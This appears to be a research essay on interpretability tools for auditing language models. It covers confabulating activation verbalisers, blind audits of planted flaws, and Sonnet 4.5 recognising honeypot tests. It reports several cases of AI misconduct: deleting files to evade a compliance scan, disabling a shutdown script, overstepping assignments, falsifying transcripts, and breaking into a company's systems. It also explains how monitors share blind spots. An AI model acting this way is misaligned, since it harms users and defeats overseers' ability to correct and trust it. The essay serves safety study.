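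Before the main training, the verbaliser learns to imitate sample descriptions written by a language model. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* asked the language model for samples in which every statement was false. After training, the autoencoder scored 0.68 on reconstruction, against 0.70 for a normal one, although a judge found 99.3% of its claims about the text implausible. The reconstruction score probably stayed high partly because nearly all the false samples still quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained on just the paragraph about that word scored 0.67.

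Reconstruction does remove some errors. In another version, every sample ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Training removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because text that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping reconstruction. A false claim that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so it may survive.

### How often the descriptions are false

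More specific claims were wrong more often. In the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about people or things in the text and 24% of claims about details. For instance, given a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a real set of royal annals that the passage didn't mention.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four released autoencoders for open models. The text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the autoencoders' assertions. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

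Yet the same descriptions were informative enough that a language model that read nothing else could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Knowing the theme is probably enough for that. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) similarly points out that a description could be matched to its conversation even if it were only an ordinary summary.

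These figures don't quite measure how often a verbaliser misdescribes the activations, because a claim can be true of the model without appearing in the text. For example, "the model suspects a test" would usually count as unsupported even if it were right. Auditors most want claims of this kind, but nobody can check them against the text.

More training may not help. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate in Claude models. Lek and colleagues propose a different training signal that limits the increase. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also developed changes to the method that reduce false claims. Their results on all auditing tests improved early in training, but long training could make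 some of those results worse.

Verbalisers that label sparse autoencoder features are compared against labels that may be wrong themselves. In *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the best verbaliser agreed with existing labels on 52% to 56% of features in two broad test sets. Other language models had written those labels, and Meng and colleagues accept that agreement with them doesn't establish that a description is correct.

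### Back to the hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their autoencoder helped agents audit the model with the 52 biases. With it, the agents could discover that the model was knowingly exploiting reward models' errors, even when they couldn't search the training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic text did not reliably help. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, for example, but nothing that connected it to reward models.

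This is some of the best evidence that an internal tool can help an auditor reach a conclusion known to be right. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the flawed model, so when it mentioned the invented Oxford paper, it may have drawn on knowledge already in its own weights instead of reading it from the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to find the flaw, but it matters to anyone who takes the verbaliser's sentence as a record of what the model was computing. The tool's advantage also disappeared when agents could search only the data from the first stage of training. They typically searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once.

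Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, which the earlier rules had undervalued, and adjusted the automatic grader until it agreed with their own grades on 22 reports. These changes seem reasonable, but a grader developed by people with no stake in the tool would be more convincing.

### Why fluent answers are risky

Readers can't judge a verbaliser's accuracy by its fluency. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that when they began training without sample descriptions, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. They keep the output readable by starting from fluent samples and penalising the verbaliser for departing from that style, so false descriptions read as well as true ones.

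A question makes the problem worse because it suggests what a good answer would look like. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one oracle about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks. The oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names and an example, "C4YOURSELF". Vague answers are also common, and an answer such as "the model is unsure about its calculation" is hard to prove wrong. Jakkli and colleagues classed 49% of an oracle's answers about reasoning problems as vague or generic.

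Sparse autoencoder labels can also be wrong, but a reader can check a label against the texts that activate the feature. A verbaliser's paragraph comes without such examples. Xuan and colleagues found that people were most likely to over-interpret the explanations they understood best, and a paragraph of plain English is easier to understand than a list of features.

Repeating a question helps to some extent. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a secret word ten times and kept the answer only if at least eight replies agreed. Accuracy rose from 47% to 94%, but they had to discard four fifths of the cases. Checking for agreement also won't reveal a mistake that the oracle makes every time. Jakkli and colleagues' oracle kept predicting "10" and "12" as the answers to arithmetic problems, including one whose answer was −8,369.

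Intervening on the model is a better check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a description suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the description to say "mouse", used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in activations, and applied that change to the model. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or a rhyme for it about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal connection, but point out that this doesn't settle whether the activity is a plan, a belief or just a tendency towards certain words.

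Šekrst and Geld also worry that a regulator might treat a verbaliser's output as testimony, and its failure to report a flaw as proof that there is none. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) show why a verbaliser's silence is weak evidence in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They trained oracles on activations from models that hid a secret word. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle recovered the word 94% of the time, while an oracle trained on a model hiding that same word recovered it only 35% of the time. Simple probes could still find the word inside the second oracle, so it had apparently learned not to say it.

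### What a clean audit rules out

A successful blind audit shows that those auditors, with those tools, could find that flaw. They may have missed other flaws because they were looking for only one.

To interpret an audit that finds nothing, we need to know how often such audits miss. Let $q$ be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a flaw of a certain kind, and $d$ the probability that the auditors would find it. If they never report a flaw that isn't there, the probability that the model has one after a clean audit is

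$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d)+(1-q)}.$$

Suppose $q$ is 10%. With the best tool in AuditBench, $d$ is 58%, and a clean audit lowers the probability to 4.5%. For the hardest models, $d$ is about 22%, and a clean audit lowers the probability only to 8%. Without an estimate of $d$, the probability after a clean audit can't be calculated.

Repeating the audit helps less than the average success rate suggests. If every audit had a 35.5% chance of success, five audits would all miss only 11% of the time, but 35.5% is an average over easy and hard flaws. For the bias against AI regulation, which chat revealed once in 16 attempts, five audits would all miss about 72% of the time. A different tool would be more useful than a sixth attempt, though the choice of layer can also change the result. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their verbaliser on a later layer of the model with the hidden objective,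 it mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

AuditBench also can't measure how often auditors report a flaw in a sound model. All 56 models have a flaw, and the agent always has to submit ten guesses, so it can't answer that nothing is wrong.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its activity. A flaw that emerges from ordinary training may be spread more widely. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports largely positive results in recovering the purpose of a model's extra training, but this was again light training added to a known model. However, the AuditBench models were specifically trained not to confess, and a natural flaw might be easier to notice if the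 model had not been taught to hide it. Nobody knows which kind of planted flaw is the best guide to a future model.

An auditing team could at least measure how often it misses flaws if someone outside the team mixed copies with planted flaws among the models to be audited, without saying which they were. If the team found all the flaws in 20 such copies, its miss rate would be below about 14% with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as a sampling bound. That limit would apply to flaws drawn from the same source as the planted ones. The mix should also include copies with no planted flaw, and the auditors should be free to report that they found nothing.

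## The use of interpretability in decisions about deployed models

When a developer decides whether to release a model, nobody knows for certain which flaws it has, if any. Since 2025 Anthropic has used evidence from inside its models to help make this decision. It publishes some of that evidence in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, tests and risks.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

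Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports results on 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, that tempt a model to act unethically in its own interest. In one, an AI assistant has been passing a company's private techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but the assistant could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but in more than 80% of them it remarked that it seemed to be in a test.

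With no failures in 100 tries, the failure rate on similar scenarios is probably below 3%. But that bound wouldn't apply to real use if the model behaved well because it had recognised a test. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, found little deception. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo could not rule out test awareness as part of the reason.

Anthropic's researchers first looked at what changed during the later stages of training. On tests for misalignment, sparse autoencoder features labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" became more active. Features for harmful AI personas became less active, and Anthropic took this drop as a hint that the model had also genuinely improved.

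The researchers then exaggerated the difference between the new model and the old one. At each step, they combined the scores $z$ that the two models gave to every possible next token:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}}).$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives Sonnet 4.5, and setting $\alpha = 1$ doubles its differences from Sonnet 4. The amplified model mentioned tests more often and sooner. In one scenario it mentioned a test when Sonnet 4.5 had not, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 can represent a scenario as a test without writing this down.

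For the main experiment, they chose 14 directions that might represent being tested. Ten were autoencoder features. They made the other four by subtracting the activations for one short text from those for another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". They pushed the model's activations away from one direction at a time while it worked through the honeypots.

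Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of honeypots. For most directions, the rate was either zero or between 1% and 5%. Suppressing ten random features as strongly as the chosen features produced no misbehaviour. In the compliance scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. With one of the testing directions suppressed, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

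These results support the claim that recognising a test contributes to Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in some scenarios, perhaps including some where it doesn't mention a test. They don't show that the model's true rate of misbehaviour is 8%. That figure is the highest from 14 directions, at strengths the researchers tuned to give the largest visible effect without garbling the text. Anthropic acknowledges that the suppression may have damaged the model's reasoning. Suppressing random features is only a partial check on this, because their strength did not match that of the four directions made from pairs of texts, and a random feature may have nothing to do with the scenario. A stricter control would suppress features that are active in these scenarios but unrelated to testing.

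The effect also varied between tests:

| Test | Mentioned a test | Misbehaved | Misbehaved after suppression, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Even with the directions suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did much better than Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in over 40% of the research scenarios. Suppression had more striking effects in longer conversations with an AI auditor. In one scenario, the unaltered model said it was being tested and refused to take part. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model kept a mine at full production after learning that the runoff was poisoning villagers. But the altered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

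Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but said this needn't involve strategic deception, since a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. It also wrote that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not be enough to predict its real-world behaviour.

Other researchers have described the result more strongly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by the Google DeepMind team, states that the model deliberately chose the most ethical action in order to pass, and that interpretability revealed a misalignment rate of roughly 8%. The same post warns that researchers easily fool themselves. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) told an audience that the suppression seemed to stop Sonnet from thinking it was in a test. The system card does not support the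 claimed motive or rate, and the model still mentioned tests in some scenarios after suppression.

A low rate of misbehaviour would not be reassuring either if the model were scheming. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* points out that a scheming model's best strategy is usually to misbehave very rarely. Researchers can check the suppression method on models with a known difference in behaviour. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently when someone is evaluating them, so researchers know what the suppression should uncover.

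### What the 2026 system cards add

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic applied similar methods to real misconduct. According to the summary *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, the model publicly posted a user's confidential code and, when asked to stop one evaluation, stopped every evaluation for all users. Features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during such episodes. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of summaries, lists other features with labels such as "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

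This supports the claim that the model represented something related to concealment at the time. It doesn't establish that the model meant to conceal anything, since a model may represent concealment just because it is working with passwords and security logs. To show more, researchers would have to compare these episodes with ones in which the model handled the same material honestly. "Guilt and shame" is an even riskier label, because most readers will take it to describe what the model felt.

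In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far. Because researchers measure those effects in tests too, the finding doesn't show that the model will behave in real use as it does in tests.

Later models also write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its steps than earlier Claude models could, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This increases the value of reading a model's internals without improving the accuracy of the available tools.

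Interpretability researchers at Anthropic also help investigate incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test by a British government institute in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its assignment in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Lindsey says that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Explaining one incident from the model's internals can suggest how to prevent a repeat, but it doesn't show how often a model will do something similar for a different reason.

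### METR's review of the risk report

Anthropic's risk reports draw a conclusion from the findings that system cards report. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk that a model's misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". In a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, Anthropic listed "exploratory interpretability investigations" as one of several kinds of evidence that the model could not undermine its own assessment. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" by August.

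METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

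The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

METR's agreement therefore gives little support to the internal evidence. A misaligned model can cause a catastrophe only if it has harmful tendencies and can act on them without anyone stopping it. Interpretability is supposed to help show whether a model has those tendencies. METR relied mainly on the models' limited ability to act on them, which could change with the next model even if its tendencies stay the same.

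Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game the existing benchmarks. Outside reviewers can therefore judge whether a developer's argument is plausible, but they have no standard test to repeat.

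### The laboratories' changes of aim

In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a much higher goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted a "brain scan" for AI that would have a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, along with many other problems. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei's own forecast was more cautious, a strong bet that this would happen within five to ten years. The optimism came from recent work on circuits and from the first blind audits. But Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had found about 30 million features in a medium-sized model and that even a small one might contain a billion concepts, which would put coverage at 3% or less.

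Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had changed direction over the previous year. It had spent much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders without knowing how low the error needed to be. When it turned to practical tasks, the results were mostly disappointing. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built from a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar inputs, but they generally did not. Autoencoders were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew what they wanted to detect or change.

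The team now chooses a measurable task that stands in for a safety problem and tries the simplest method first. In one investigation, a Gemini model working through maths problems sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish the problems and saw the shutdown as an obstacle. The researchers predicted that the model would comply if the prompt said shutdown took priority, and it always did. They confirmed this prediction without looking inside the model. The result supports their explanation in this setting, but it doesn't show that a model would accept shutdown when the instructions were less clear.

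Anthropic's team announced in December 2026 that it was changing its aim. Lindsey gives the practical reasons that models' written reasoning may become less informative and that recent incidents need explaining. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had also proved difficult, while turning internal activity into text was going better. Monitors based on such tools already run on Anthropic's deployed models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to meet the 2027 goal if the deadline was the start of the year.

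### Whether full understanding is still worth pursuing

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, no longer expects interpretability to provide strong guarantees. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says that models contain too many complications for researchers to understand enough of them. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes his view that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". One well-supported example is enough to show that a model deceives, but ruling out deception would require the kind of complete account needed for enumerative safety.

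Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large models are complex systems, like weather or brains, and that nobody should expect to reduce one to a mechanism simple enough for people to understand. They would rather study patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study storms without following each molecule. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment partly supports them, since some of its directions came from just a pair of short texts. Nanda's remark that near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this case is also fair. But autoencoders, which were built in pursuit of that understanding, helped the researchers notice what had changed in training, and suppressing one autoencoder feature had some of the broadest effects.

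Many researchers still want to explain neural networks in full. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on it, and names Leo Gao and Chris Olah among them. Gao argues that circuits have been getting simpler and more faithful, and that knowing the mechanism can settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model that acts strangely is scheming. The Alignment Research Center also hopes to account for whole networks, though using estimates that people may not be able to read.

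A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for, and that researchers pressed for quick results may stop attempting anything that could solve the problem. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on every task, only work that scores well will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. This seems right about research, where understanding may take years to become useful. But a tool that improves understanding without detecting anything new is less useful for a release decision next month.

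### Whether layers of defence multiply

If no single method can rule out deception, a developer can combine several, such as behavioural tests, monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and tools that read its activations. If each method misses 10% of dangerous behaviour and the misses are independent, two methods together miss 1% and three miss 0.1%.

But suppose 5% of dangerous behaviour is of a kind that escapes every layer, and the layers err independently only on the rest. For each to miss 10% overall, it must miss about 5.3% of the rest. With $n$ layers, the share that gets through is

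$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^{\,n}.$$

| Layers | Missed, if independent | Missed, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Each layer has the same miss rate in both columns, so we can't tell which column applies by measuring the layers separately. With the shared blind spot, the combined miss rate of three layers is fifty times the product of their separate rates, and adding a fourth layer would hardly lower it.

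The layers of checking may share a blind spot when a model recognises that it is being tested. If the model behaves well for that reason, it will pass the behavioural tests and may write nothing suspicious, and its activations may contain little trace of what it would do elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. AI models also do much of the checking, including labelling features and reviewing transcripts, so a mistake common to these models could weaken several layers at once.

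The report combines evidence in a similar way when it concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It draws on four lines of evidence, each of which on its own supports only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If two independent findings each reduce the odds of misalignment by a factor of five, together they reduce them by a factor of 25. But two of the report's lines of evidence are experience with earlier models and the current alignment assessment. If earlier models seemed safe because similar assessments found nothing, a flaw that such assessments can't detect would undermine both lines, and together they could reduce the odds by a factor close to five.

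Still, reading activations may fail in different cases from reading text. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The outside investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts written by agents that had researched how to falsify them. The agents had succeeded in small ways in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions interpretability. The agents could not have altered their activations by editing a transcript, though readings of those activations could also have been wrong.

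For this reason, adding a weak layer can help more than adding a strong one. Suppose a monitor of written reasoning misses 10% of dangerous behaviour. A second, equally good monitor of the same kind might miss 90% of what the first one misses, leaving 9% undetected. An activation monitor that misses half of all dangerous behaviour, but independently of the first monitor, would leave 5%. This is the best argument for Nanda's position. It holds even if interpretability is unreliable, but it requires evidence that the monitors miss different behaviour, and the blind audits give mixed evidence on this. Different tools found different flaws, but on the models that were hardest to audit, none did much better than conversation alone.

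A layer of safeguards must also be running to be useful. OpenAI said that its usual monitor would have caught the first relevant activity more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor was not switched on. Anthropic discovered that one of its classifiers for chemical and biological risks had left a gap for eleven months.

Combining checks in sequence can make detection worse. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an automatic scan reduced 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic could find an incident only if both stages caught it, so if each stage caught 90% of the incidents that reached it, the two together would catch 81%. The search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. With four known cases, that result is compatible with a search that catches as few as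 47% of incidents. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than others, because an earlier search had already found them.

Developers could also use planted flaws to measure the overlap between layers, by counting the flaws that every layer missed. If the layers together caught every flaw in a set of 56 models, the size of AuditBench, developers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the joint miss rate was below about 5%. To support the 0.1% rate calculated by multiplying the layers' individual miss rates, they would need to test about 3,000 flawed models with no joint misses.
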